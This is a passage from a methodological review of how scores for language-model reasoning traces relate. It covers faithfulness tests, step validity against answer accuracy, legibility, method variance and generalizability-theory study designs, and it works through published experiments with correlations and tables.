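Method variance also affects comparisons of whole models. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks of ability and safety. They dropped eight whose scores barely separated the models or depended on answer formatting, then correlated the model rankings from the other 48. Benchmarks of different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often correlated as strongly as benchmarks of the same ability. Safety benchmarks for the same concept often correlated weakly.

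The researchers also tested what makes two rankings similar, using benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests). They used regression to predict each pair's correlation from whether the benchmarks shared a concept and whether they shared a scoring format (multiple choice, exact matching of written answers, or a judge model). The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When the researchers distinguished only between judge-scored benchmarks and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.058.

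This suggests that if a judge scores both properties in a study of traces, part of the correlation may come from the judging. But these benchmarks measure answers, not traces. Their designers also didn't pair every concept with every format, so the regression can't fully separate the influence of concept from that of format. Strong models also tend to do well at both knowledge and reasoning, which makes the rankings similar even if the two abilities are separate within a model. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't remove this influence of general ability.

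The table can still show that a score is badly named. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes a question about who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right response is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. Across models, BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

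### Do faithfulness tests agree?

Agreement between faithfulness tests depends on how much the tests have in common. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked four models multiple-choice questions in eight languages and edited their traces in four ways: keeping only the first third, replacing the text with dots, swapping one word for its opposite, and rewriting most of the trace. They scored every edit by the fall in the answer's probability, the fall in its log probability, and whether the answer changed. Across single traces, all the correlations between these scores were at least 0.67. The two probability scores had rank correlations of 0.92 to 1.00.

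These figures show that the choice of formula makes little difference, but they are weak evidence that the scores measure faithfulness. All three scores use the same edit and the same model outputs, so they share any error in either. The formulas also almost guarantee the near-perfect rank correlations. The typical answer had a probability of about 1 before the edit. If its probability afterwards is p, two of the scores are approximately 1 − p and −log p, which always put traces in the same order.

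Changing the edit is a better test, and it altered some of the conclusions. On questions that need factual knowledge, models relied more on their traces in languages with less training text under three of the edits, but there was no clear trend when only the first third was kept. On questions that need reasoning, keeping only the first third showed models relying more on their traces in languages with plenty of training text. None of the other edits showed a significant trend towards more reliance in languages with less training text.

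*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* compares two measures that differ more from each other. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into many features that researchers treat as concepts. An overlap score measures how similar the active concepts are when the model answers directly and when it answers after writing a trace. A causal score measures how much the probability of the direct answer falls when the researchers remove the shared concepts.

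Across five models and four datasets, the rank correlations between overlap and causal scores were "negligible to weak", and some were negative in the models' early layers. Of the cases with above-median overlap, 54% also had an above-median causal score, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated. If the scores were normally distributed, this would correspond to a correlation of about 0.13.

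Noise probably doesn't explain such a low correlation. In a check on one model, causal scores from differently configured autoencoders correlated at more than 0.8, and overlap scores correlated moderately. Even if the overlap score had a reliability of only 0.4, the maximum observable correlation would be √(0.8 × 0.4), or about 0.57, and correcting for noise would raise the correlation to only about 0.23. The true maximum may be lower, because the check reused the same traces and averaged over layers.

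A restricted range may contribute. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered the same way with and without a trace, and overlap was fairly high throughout. Confidence also matters, since an answer's probability can't fall by more than 0.3 if it starts at 0.3, however much the answer depends on the shared concepts.

The measures may also capture different constructs under the same name. The paper treats overlap as self-consistency, which it considers necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Resck and colleagues likewise say their edits show whether an answer depends on the trace, not whether the trace reveals everything that drove the answer. The hint test checks for this kind of disclosure. An answer can depend on a trace that omits the hint, so a weak correlation between an editing test and a hint test is not necessarily evidence against either test.

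A test may also be invalid. For example, the causal score removes concepts from a run in which the model wrote no trace. A model that ignored its trace and worked out the answer the same way with or without one could still score highly.

Repeating each test on new traces would show how much of the disagreement is noise. If the tests are reliable, researchers can then compare several tests of each narrower construct. If the editing tests agree with one another, and so do several tests of disclosure, but the two groups don't agree, then "faithfulness" refers to at least two constructs. A reliable test that agrees with no other test of its supposed construct is suspect. But correlations can't show which of two disagreeing tests is wrong. Determining that requires traces whose real influence on the answer is known.

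### An earlier table for concept explanations

Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, had already used Campbell and Fiske's table on a related problem. They studied 200 concepts inside Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They defined faithfulness as how much the model's output changed when they disturbed a concept, and readability as how similar the words most strongly linked to the concept were to each other. They dropped four measures with reliabilities below 0.9, including one that relied on GPT-4.

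The remaining faithfulness measures agreed with one another at an average Kendall's τ of about 0.5. Agreement was higher between measures that disturbed the concept in the same way or compared outputs in the same way, which is a sign of method variance. Faithfulness and readability correlated at 0.0 to 0.3. (For normally distributed scores, a τ of 0.5 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.71, and 0.3 to about 0.45.)

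Li and colleagues interpret the lower correlations as confirming that faithfulness and readability are distinct. But every faithfulness measure scored a change in the model's output, and every readability measure scored the similarity of words, so comparing the two properties also meant comparing two methods. The table doesn't include a correlation between faithfulness and readability measured by the same method, so the low correlations could partly reflect the difference in methods.

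Their comparison with human ratings is more complete. It covers two kinds of readability: the similarity of the words that activate a concept (input) and of the words that the concept makes more likely (output). People rated both kinds, and Li and colleagues also computed both automatically. The automatic and human scores had rank correlations of 0.70 for input and 0.80 for output. Across the two kinds, the correlations were only 0.24 and 0.23. The formula from the invented table then gives

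√( (0.24 × 0.23) / (0.70 × 0.80) ) = 0.31

Input and output readability therefore seem to be largely separate properties, at least for these concepts, even though both are called readability.

### Testing whether two constructs are distinct

If two scores measure the same construct and differ only by random error, their corrected correlation should be 1. Two scores therefore count as distinct only if the confidence interval for that correlation is clearly below 1. If the correlation is negative, the interval must be clearly above −1, since a score that perfectly reverses another adds no information.

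Suppose two scores correlate at 0.70 over 200 independent traces and have known reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.75. The corrected correlation is 0.70 / √0.60, or 0.90, with a 95% interval of 0.80 to 0.99. The interval barely excludes 1, and would probably include it if we allowed for uncertainty in the reliabilities. With 2,000 traces, the interval would be 0.87 to 0.93, which is much stronger evidence that the scores don't measure a single construct.

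In a test of whether constructs are distinct, the cautious choice is to use low estimates of the reliabilities, because high ones make the constructs look more separate than they are. Li and Ni's rule uses high estimates instead, to avoid exaggerating a correlation.

Method variance can invalidate the test of whether two properties are distinct. In the invented table, the judge and the behavioural test of faithfulness have a corrected correlation of 0.61. With a thousand traces, the interval would lie far below 1, which would wrongly imply that the two methods measure different properties. Using the same judge for two properties can inflate their correlation and hide a real distinction. The ratio of correlations between methods avoids both problems when its assumptions hold, and researchers can compute an interval for it by resampling the traces, or the models if the claim is about models.

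Researchers also disagree about how far below 1 the interval must lie. With enough data, a correlation of 0.98 differs significantly from 1, but few people would want separate scores for two properties that similar. Many researchers therefore use a stricter cut-off, commonly 0.85 or 0.90. The interval from 2,000 traces, 0.87 to 0.93, passes if the cut-off is 1, fails if it is 0.85, and is inconclusive if it is 0.90.

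The right choice among these numbers depends on the use, so it can't be settled on statistical grounds alone. When models' true averages on two properties correlate at 0.90, the better of two random models on one property is also better on the other about 86% of the time. That may be good enough for choosing a model to solve homework problems. But an overseer who relies on legible traces to reveal what drove an answer may care mostly about the other 14% of cases, where the model that is better on one property is worse on the other.

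## Experiments with traces that can be checked

To find out which of two disagreeing scores is wrong, researchers need traces whose properties they already know. For step validity, they can invent a task in which a program can check every step. The program and the answer key both give the same result every time they score the same trace, so random scoring error can't weaken the correlation between step validity and answer correctness. If the correlation is still low, the cause must be something else, such as unequal pass rates, the checker's rules or a weak relation between the properties themselves. Researchers can also train models on deliberately faulty traces to see how accuracy changes when step validity changes.

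### School mathematics with a known solution

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used iGSM, a program that generates school-level word problems along with the steps needed to solve them. In one problem, each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (parts of the gut), for a total of 39 organs. The trace records this total as 16 because iGSM keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23.

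Their checker accepts a trace if it can be parsed, defines every quantity before using it, uses the right inputs at each step, and gets the arithmetic right. They trained a small model (124 million parameters) from scratch on correct traces for problems with up to 15 operations. They tested it on 4,096 problems at each of several difficulty levels, always taking the model's most probable output.

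On problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of correct answers came with an invalid trace, compared with 31.6% on problems with 23 operations. These percentages cover only correct answers, so they aren't correlations. The table also includes the wrong answers and gives phi, calculated from the counts, with the maximum phi that the two pass rates allow. Three of the "valid, wrong" counts and one "valid, correct" count come from subtraction.

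| Operations | Valid, correct | Valid, wrong | Invalid, correct | Invalid, wrong | φ | Highest possible φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,027 | 20 | 20 | 29 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 3,154 | 132 | 256 | 554 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 21 | 2,788 | 115 | 397 | 796 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 22 | 2,181 | 141 | 595 | 1,179 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 23 | 1,626 | 109 | 750 | 1,611 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

Puduppully and colleagues write that the correlation drops on longer problems. Phi does fall from 0.69 at 20 operations to 0.62 at 23, but it is 0.59 at 15 operations, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.70 because the estimate depends on a few dozen failures. At 15 operations, 99.5% of correct answers have valid traces, but 98.8% of all traces are valid, so the figure would be 98.8% even if validity and correctness were unrelated. At 23 operations, 68% of traces with correct answers are valid, compared with 42% of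 all traces.

The relation between step validity and accuracy is therefore fairly strong at every difficulty. The share of correct answers that have valid traces changes most with difficulty. An overseer who checks only answers would miss 20 invalid traces at 15 operations and 750 at 23.

A second training run reproduced the share of correct answers with valid traces (68%) but not the accuracy on the hardest problems, which was 47.3%, compared with 58.0% in the first run. In a third run, twice as long, 71% of the correct answers had valid traces.

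### What the checker counts as an error

A perfectly repeatable checker can still put the boundary between valid and invalid traces in the wrong place. Of the 750 invalid traces with correct answers at 23 operations, the checker could not parse 352. Another 234 used a wrong quantity but still got the right number, for example by adding the number of manatees in a marsh instead of the number of glands in a manatee, which happened to be the same. In a further 119, a later multiplication by zero removed the error.

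Such coincidences are common when a quantity can take only 23 values, so fewer faulty traces would probably reach the correct answer in ordinary arithmetic. Whether the 234 traces should count as invalid depends on the purpose. Their numbers are right, but their reasoning would give a wrong answer if the problem's figures changed. Counting them as valid would lower the share of correct answers with invalid traces from 31.6% to 21.7% and raise phi from 0.62 to 0.71.

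The checker is also too lenient because it does not check whether a step should add or multiply, so a trace can pass and still reach a wrong answer. If this explains all 109 valid traces with wrong answers, failing them would raise phi to 0.69. Both changes together would raise it to 0.78.

### Mazes and the direction of a prediction

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models of about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training traces recorded the steps of A\*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of cells to explore and repeatedly picks the most promising one. Each line of a trace adds a cell to the list or marks one as explored. A checker replays these steps and rejects the trace at the first illegal action, such as entering a wall. It also rejects a trace if the model's final path differs from the one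 the search found.

One model was trained on mazes without loops, made by Wilson's algorithm, and another on cave-like mazes with randomly placed walls. Both were tested on 1,000 mazes of each of five kinds. On the kind it was trained on, the Wilson model found a correct path in 79.9% of mazes, and 97.7% of those paths had valid traces. The corresponding figures for the cave model were 56.2% and 81.1%.

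Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that there is a "pronounced lack of correlation" between correct solutions and valid traces. They argue that if validity reliably predicted a correct path, every correct path would have a valid trace. This reverses the prediction, which has to be tested by counting how many valid traces have correct paths. That share is about 97% for the cave model and 98% for the Wilson model, calculated from the published accuracies and the overall shares of error-free traces.

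The same figures give approximate correlations over all five kinds of maze:

| Model | Correct paths | Valid traces | φ | Highest possible φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 43% | 43% | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Wilson, after reinforcement learning | 49% | 48% | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Cave | 45% | 40% | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Cave, after reinforcement learning | 68% | 33% | 0.46 | 0.48 |

These correlations were very strong before reinforcement learning (further training that rewards good outputs). Pooling the five kinds of maze inflates the Wilson figures somewhat, because that model failed on nearly all mazes of two kinds. On the other three kinds, phi was about 0.89 before reinforcement learning.

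The checker's rules also contribute to the correlation. The checker accepts a trace only if it completes a legal search and matches the final path, which almost guarantees that the path is correct. In 6.7% of the cave model's outputs, the first error was a mismatch between trace and path. If the checker had accepted those traces and all their paths were wrong, phi would have been about 0.72 instead of 0.86. In these outputs, the model can't simply have copied the final path from the trace, because the two differ.

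Reinforcement learning caused a real weakening of the link between valid traces and correct answers in the cave model. Its accuracy rose on all five kinds of maze while the number of valid traces fell, and by the end more than half of its correct paths followed an invalid trace. Phi roughly halved, although the model's design and the checker stayed the same. The Wilson model went through the same kind of training without this change, so rewarding correct answers doesn't always have this effect.

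In a separate experiment with fewer training mazes, the share of correct paths that had valid traces fell from 93.2% on the easiest mazes to 51.8% on the hardest. Phi can't be calculated exactly because the published figures don't include valid traces with wrong paths, but it was at most 0.89 on the easiest mazes and 0.69 on the hardest.

Part of this decline may only reflect length, because a single bad action invalidates a whole trace. If each action had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, 82% of a model's 200-action traces would be valid but only 41% of its 900-action traces. Reporting the share of valid actions alongside the pass/fail verdict would show whether the actions themselves got worse on longer traces.

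### Training on traces from other problems

Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on "swapped" data, in which each maze had its correct path but a search trace from another maze. These models never produced a valid trace. On Wilson mazes, the swapped model found 83.3% of paths, compared with 79.9% for the model trained on correct traces and 10.0% for one trained without traces. Among models trained on cave-like mazes, the swapped model scored 89.1% and the one trained on correct traces scored 56.2%.

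The benefit therefore did not depend on training with valid traces, at least for these small models. However, when Qwen3-8B, a larger, pretrained model, was trained on Wilson mazes with correct traces, it solved 99.3% of the mazes in a related but unfamiliar style, always with a valid trace. After training with swapped traces, it solved 76.6%, about the same as after training without traces (78.2%).

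In school mathematics, Puduppully and colleagues found that a model trained on swapped traces correctly answered 82% of problems with up to 15 operations. Many of those problems were short, however, and a model trained without traces answered 88% correctly. On problems with 23 operations, the model trained on swapped traces scored 17%, close to the 15% it could get by always answering zero, while the model trained on correct traces scored 58%. Long calculations seem to need intermediate results that a trace from another problem can't supply.

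A milder form of damage did not have this effect. A model trained on traces with the words and symbols scrambled in roughly the first tenth of their sentences reached 60% at 23 operations, slightly more than with clean traces. None of its traces passed the checker, because each began with a scrambled block, but the rest of each trace was well formed and may have contained most of the useful calculation. A pass/fail check gives such a trace the same verdict as one from an unrelated problem, although only the former helps the model with long problems.

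The correlation between step validity and accuracy can't be calculated across traces from any of the swapped or scrambled models, because all those traces fail the validity check. These experiments show that a model can be accurate without writing valid traces, but not that validity and accuracy are weakly related in ordinary models, whose developers don't deliberately pair correct answers with unrelated working.

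### Wrong facts and right answers

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tried a similar manipulation on questions about short texts. One data set includes questions such as where else a person worked while employed at a certain university. The trace has two steps, which identify the type of question and quote the relevant fact, so a program can check both. The researchers fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, on correct answers with either correct traces or traces that gave the wrong question type and the wrong fact.

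| Data set | Model | No traces | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp (overlapping events) | Qwen | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp | Llama | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| MARCO (web searches) | Qwen | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO | Llama | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI (short logic exercises) | Qwen | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI | Llama | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

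Training on incorrect traces gave higher accuracy than training on correct ones in three of the six comparisons and lower accuracy in the other three. With a larger Llama model on CoTemp, accuracy was 82.0% with correct traces and 79.3% with incorrect ones. In four of the six comparisons, training without any traces did at least as well as training with correct ones. Correct working in the training data had no consistent benefit here, possibly because these questions need little working.

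Bhambri and colleagues then used a chi-squared test to check whether trace correctness and answer correctness were independent. The test statistic was 0.34 for one model and 2.93 for the other, both below the 3.84 needed for significance, and they conclude that the hypothesis of independence "is correct". A non-significant result can't establish independence by itself, but the strength of the association can be estimated with phi, the square root of the ratio of chi-squared to the number of questions. Even with the smallest of the three test sets, which has 376 questions, phi would be at most 0.09.

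Noise can't explain such a small value, because a program checked the traces. The low maximum possible phi can explain only part of it. On CoTemp, for example, the Qwen model trained on incorrect traces named the right type of question 20% of the time and answered 64% of questions correctly, so phi could have been as high as 0.38.

The training is a more likely explanation. The test covered only models trained on incorrect traces, and that training rewarded them for giving an answer that did not follow from the trace. The result is therefore weak evidence about models trained on correct traces. For those models, the published percentages can't be combined into a two-by-two table of trace and answer correctness. Bhambri and colleagues report correct traces followed by wrong answers in over 93% of MARCO samples, but both models answered more than a quarter of the questions correctly, so these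 figures can't be shares of the same total.

### Traces that train well and traces that people like

The same study compared accuracy with how legible the traces were to people. Bhambri and colleagues fine-tuned models on four kinds of trace for the CoTemp questions: the long reasoning of DeepSeek R1 (a large reasoning model), summaries of that reasoning, explanations written afterwards, and the correct two-step traces. Most models were most accurate when trained on R1's traces and least accurate when trained on the two-step traces.

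They also recruited 100 people, 25 for each kind of trace, and showed each person five examples. People found R1's traces, which had trained models best, the hardest to read. On six statements about how predictable, understandable and complete the reasoning was, R1's traces averaged about 3.4 out of 5, compared with about 4.8 for the two-step traces. For mental demand, effort and frustration, R1's traces averaged 4.6 and the two-step traces 2.5.

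The study compares four kinds of trace, so it has only four data points on how legibility relates to usefulness in training. The four kinds also differ in length, content and origin, any of which could matter more for training than legibility does. For example, R1's traces compare many dates and rule out alternatives, while a two-step trace just names a relation and quotes a fact. The study gives developers good reason not to assume that one kind of trace will be both legible and useful in training, but it doesn't show that the clearer of two R1 traces would be worse for training.

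The ratings also measure how clear people thought the traces were. Some of the statements were about faithfulness, which readers can't judge from the text alone.

### Rewarding one property at a time

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, present REMUL, a method that also trains models for this property directly. A model writes a trace, and three listener models each receive the first 25%, 50% or 75% of it and continue to an answer. The writer earns a reward whenever a listener reaches the same answer as the writer, whether or not that answer is correct. A separate stage of training then improves correctness.

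For comparison, they trained models with only the listener reward, only a reward for correct answers, or the sum of the two. The table gives averages over four reasoning benchmarks for Qwen3-14B. The hint column gives the percentage of cases in which the model acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer. One judge model scored legibility on the 0-to-4 scale of Emmons and colleagues, and the scores were converted to percentages.

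| Training | Accuracy | Hint acknowledged | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 65.9 | 93.2 |
| Listener reward only | 48.1 | 69.9 | 94.7 |
| Correctness reward only | 54.0 | 63.6 | 91.1 |
| Both in one reward | 49.8 | 63.7 | 93.2 |
| REMUL (separate stages) | 53.0 | 68.4 | 94.1 |

Training with the listener reward alone, which Sivakumaran and colleagues call training for faithfulness, raised legibility by 1.5 points and lowered accuracy. Training for correctness alone lowered legibility by 2.1 points and raised accuracy. Each change in legibility was in the same direction on all four benchmarks. But the changes are small and reported without confidence intervals. All the averages are also above 90, so the scale may have little room to show improvement.

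Accuracy and legibility would have a strong negative correlation across these three versions of the model (untrained and trained with each reward alone). But REMUL improved both over the untrained model. A correlation across training methods therefore depends on which methods the researchers include, and a trade-off between two rewards doesn't mean that a model can't improve on both properties.

The link between faithfulness and legibility is less certain, because the listener reward resembles a legibility score in measuring how well other models can follow a trace, much like the usefulness score of Roytburg and colleagues. A model could get a high reward for a clear argument that had no influence on its own answer. Legibility may have risen simply because a judge model also rates traces that other models can follow as clear. The increase in acknowledged hints is better evidence that faithfulness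 improved too.

Sivakumaran and colleagues also ran two tests that cut traces short or insert mistakes. These tests measure how much accuracy the model loses, so a less accurate model can look more faithful. That could explain some of the gain from the listener reward. It can't explain REMUL's average gains on both tests, since REMUL also raised accuracy.

Another version of the model, trained specifically to acknowledge hints, did so 78.4% of the time. But its scores on both other tests fell, even though its accuracy had also fallen. Measures of faithfulness can diverge like this when they cover different constructs.

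### When a faithfulness score is close to chance

No program can check faithfulness the way one can check step validity. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) points out that there is no ground truth for a model's underlying reasoning, so researchers have to use proxies. They can assess a proxy by comparing it with human labels, though these are imperfect too.

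*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) made this comparison for a score based on removing steps from the trace, and concluded that such metrics fail to detect unfaithfulness where models are wrong. This failure would distort any correlation between the score and accuracy, which depends on comparing right answers with wrong ones. Suppose 20% of traces with right answers and 50% of those with wrong answers are unfaithful. If a score works perfectly on right answers but flags a random 20% of the wrong ones, it will flag 20% of each group and show no relation between faithfulness and accuracy.

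The benchmark's labels combined faithfulness with answer correctness in four codes, and its documentation swapped the codes for correct and incorrect answers. Anyone who relied on the documentation would have reversed the sign of the correlation between faithfulness and accuracy. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* found the mistake by comparing the codes with the models' stored answers.

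Now suppose a score is barely better than chance for all traces. Given one faithful and one unfaithful trace, it ranks the faithful one higher 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If the score is normally distributed within each group and the groups are equally large, its correlation with true faithfulness is only about 0.09. Call this correlation v. If the rest of the score is unrelated to accuracy, then

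r<sub>observed</sub> = v × r<sub>true</sub>

A true correlation of 0.8 between faithfulness and accuracy would appear as 0.07, and a study would need about 1,600 traces to have a good chance of detecting it. Repeating the test would not help if it gave the same verdicts each time.

The rest of the score may also be related to accuracy, as it was in the "disguised accuracy" measure that Bentham and colleagues examined. Without an assumption about it, the observed correlation only limits the true one to the range

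r<sub>observed</sub> v ± √((1 − r<sub>observed</sub>²)(1 − v²))

If the observed correlation is 0.25 and v is 0.09, the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.94 to 0.99. Even if v were 0.9, the range would be −0.20 to 0.65. A score close to chance therefore gives almost no evidence of how faithfulness relates to accuracy, whether the observed correlation is weak or strong.

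## A study design that separates noise, range and level

The experiments with checkable traces removed the scoring error from one property. A study of ordinary traces can't remove it, but it can measure it by repeating each measurement. Suppose 20 models all answer the same 200 questions, and each model writes eight traces per question, which makes 32,000 traces. The team scores every trace for step validity and for faithfulness, and scores each property at least twice. Different comparisons within these data reveal different problems:

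| Comparison | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Two scorings of one trace | error in the scoring |
| Two scoring methods for one property | variation that comes from the method |
| Eight traces by one model for one question | chance differences between attempts |
| One question across all models | differences in difficulty |
| Spread of these models' averages and of a wider group's | restricted range |
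| Correlations between models, questions and attempts | a relation that changes with the level |

The two scorings must be independent, so running the same judge model twice is not enough. In a pilot for *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge gave 20 responses exactly the same scores on both runs. Its reliability was therefore 1.000, but a bad judge that repeated its scores would have got the same result. Varying the wording of the judge's instructions is more informative. In simulations of a judge that always gives the same score for a given wording, three wordings gave an average reliability of 0.865.

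Using two judge models may not be enough either. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate transcripts of mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching. The models agreed with one another more than with trained human raters, so they probably shared some errors. Using different methods is safer, such as a mechanical check and a human reader for step validity, or two kinds of edit for faithfulness. The hint test suits this design poorly because it leaves a different set of questions for each model.

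Scoring everything twice would take 128,000 scorings. If one method is expensive, the team can apply it to a random tenth of the traces and still estimate the scoring error.

### Splitting the variance

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set out in 1972, divides the variance of a score among several sources instead of only a stable part and an error. For one property, average the scorings of each trace and write

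X<sub>mit</sub> = μ + M<sub>m</sub> + I<sub>i</sub> + C<sub>mi</sub> + T<sub>mit</sub>

The terms are:

- μ, the overall average;
- M<sub>m</sub>, how far model m's average lies above or below μ;
- I<sub>i</sub>, the same for question i across all models;
- C<sub>mi</sub>, the interaction, which is how much better or worse model m does on question i than the two averages predict;
- T<sub>mit</sub>, the residual, which contains whatever distinguishes trace t from the model's other traces for that question, including scoring error.

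If the terms are independent, their variances add up to the variance of X. For the worked example, suppose the shares of that variance are 0.10 for models, 0.30 for questions, 0.20 for the interaction and 0.40 for the residual.

*ReasonBENCH* (2025) split the variance of real scores in a similar way. Differences between whole runs of a test explained only about 1% of the variance, while about a quarter remained unexplained. The 1% measures only whether one run is better than another overall. Chance differences between attempts at a single question would fall in the unexplained quarter, so the 1% doesn't show that repeated attempts agree.

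Judges can add variance to scores. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven providers scored the same texts, and only 34.4% of the variance in the scores came from differences between the texts. Part of the rest arose because some providers' models gave higher scores overall. These differences between judges are harmless if every judge scores every trace, but they add noise if a team splits its traces among several judges.

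### Which differences count as error

Reliability depends on what the researchers want to generalise to, which Li and Ni propose deciding before the analysis. If the description of a result specifies a setting, as in "two-shot accuracy", they report each value of that setting separately. They average over unspecified differences, such as interchangeable wordings of a prompt. When in doubt, they report separately, because wrongly averaging can hide a reversal, while wrongly separating only reduces statistical power.

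*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds that collecting more data within one design shrinks the error from questions, wordings and repeats, but not the effect of a fixed choice such as the temperature or the scoring method. The wordings must also measure the same construct. In a study of legibility, a prompt that asks for a short explanation is probably not interchangeable with one that asks for full working.

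Researchers also have to distinguish comparisons from absolute levels. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives a coefficient for each. With models in place of its patients, they are

Eρ² = σ<sub>M</sub>² / (σ<sub>M</sub>² + σ<sub>δ</sub>²) and Φ = σ<sub>M</sub>² / (σ<sub>M</sub>² + σ<sub>Δ</sub>²)

σ<sub>M</sub>² is the variance between models, σ<sub>δ</sub>² is the variance of errors that affect models differently, and σ<sub>Δ</sub>² also includes errors that shift all models together. Eρ² is the appropriate coefficient for correlations, and Φ is the appropriate one for claims that a model passes a fixed standard.

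### Reliability with 20 models, 200 questions and eight traces

Take one model first, and treat the 200 questions as a fixed set. Its scores differ between questions because some are harder for every model (0.30) and some are harder for this model in particular (0.20). The reliability of one trace per question is therefore

0.50 / (0.50 + 0.40) = 0.56

and that of an average over eight traces is

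0.50 / (0.50 + 0.40/8) = 0.91

The value for one trace is slightly below the range of 0.59 to 0.95 that *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured for models on a programming benchmark.

For a claim about models in general, the questions count as a random sample, so the interaction becomes an error. A model that happens to suit these 200 questions might do worse on another 200. Each model's average covers 200 questions and 1,600 traces, so its reliability is

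0.10 / (0.10 + 0.20/200 + 0.40/1,600) = 0.99

Every model answers the same questions, so the 0.30 for questions doesn't appear. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the same idea to compare two models by splitting the variance of the difference between their scores.

Now suppose the models are so alike that their variance is 0.001 instead of 0.10, and nothing else changes. The reliability of their averages falls to

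0.001 / (0.001 + 0.001 + 0.00025) = 0.44

If both scores have this reliability and their errors are unrelated, a true correlation of 0.5 between models will appear as about 0.22. Unlimited traces on the same questions would raise the reliability only to 0.50, because the choice of questions would still add error. Dividing the same 1,600 traces per model among 800 questions, with two traces each, would raise the between-model reliability to 0.67 but lower the within-model reliability from 0.91 to 0.71. The best division therefore depends on whether the between-model or within-model claim matters more.

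### A mixed model for two scores

Generalizability theory describes one score at a time. To estimate correlations, the team can fit a mixed-effects regression to both properties at once:

Y<sub>pmits</sub> = μ<sub>p</sub> + M<sub>pm</sub> + I<sub>pi</sub> + C<sub>pmi</sub> + T<sub>pmit</sub> + E<sub>pmits</sub>

The new subscript p is 1 for step validity and 2 for faithfulness, and s indexes the scorings of a trace. With at least two scorings, we can separate the scoring error E from T, which now contains only real differences between traces.

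Every model has two values of M, one for each property. The regression treats these pairs as draws from a joint normal distribution with averages of zero, variances σ<sub>M1</sub>² and σ<sub>M2</sub>², and covariance

Cov(M<sub>1m</sub>, M<sub>2m</sub>) = ρ<sub>M</sub> σ<sub>M1</sub> σ<sub>M2</sub>

The pairs of I, C and T have their own variances and correlations. This gives four correlations, each the answer to a different question:

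- ρ<sub>M</sub>: do models with more valid steps on average also write more faithful traces on average?
- ρ<sub>I</sub>: do the questions that generally produce valid steps also produce faithful traces?
- ρ<sub>C</sub>: if a question suits one model unusually well on step validity, does it also suit that model on faithfulness?
- ρ<sub>T</sub>: among one model's attempts at one question, are the more valid traces also more faithful?

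The scoring errors have variances but are uncorrelated in this version. None of the four correlations includes E, so scoring error doesn't shrink them. Chance differences between attempts are part of T, so they don't shrink the other three correlations.

The method has a precedent in educational testing. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) estimated covariances as well as variances for essay scores from human and AI raters, though for only 30 writers.

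The invented correlation of 0.25 shows what separate estimates can add. Suppose both scores have the variance shares of the worked example. The true correlation is −0.5 between models, 0.6 for questions and for the interaction, and 0 for the residual. Ordinary correlations would then be:

| Data points | Observed correlation |
|---|---|
| All 32,000 traces, pooled | 0.25 |
| 200 questions, one model, one trace each | 0.33 |
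| 200 questions, one model, averages of eight traces | 0.55 |
| 20 model averages | −0.49 |

The pooled 0.25 describes none of these relations. Apart from chance, the mixed model would recover the −0.5 and the 0.6.

The second scoring matters most for ρ<sub>T</sub>. If scoring error accounts for 0.15 of the residual variance of 0.40, a trace's score has a reliability of 0.25/0.40, or 0.63, for comparing attempts at the same question. Only more or better scorings would improve this reliability. Collecting more traces wouldn't, because the trace is now the unit of analysis.

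### Noisy tasks in cognitive psychology

Psychologists have already used such models on a similar puzzle. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of a word that spells a different colour. In the flanker task, they report the direction of an arrow surrounded by arrows that point the other way. The conflict slows people down in both tasks. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* (Rouder, Kumar and Haaf, 2023) collected 12 data sets, and the correlation between the two slowdowns did not exceed 0.23 in any of them. This was a puzzle because many psychologists thought that both slowdowns measured one ability to suppress distractions.

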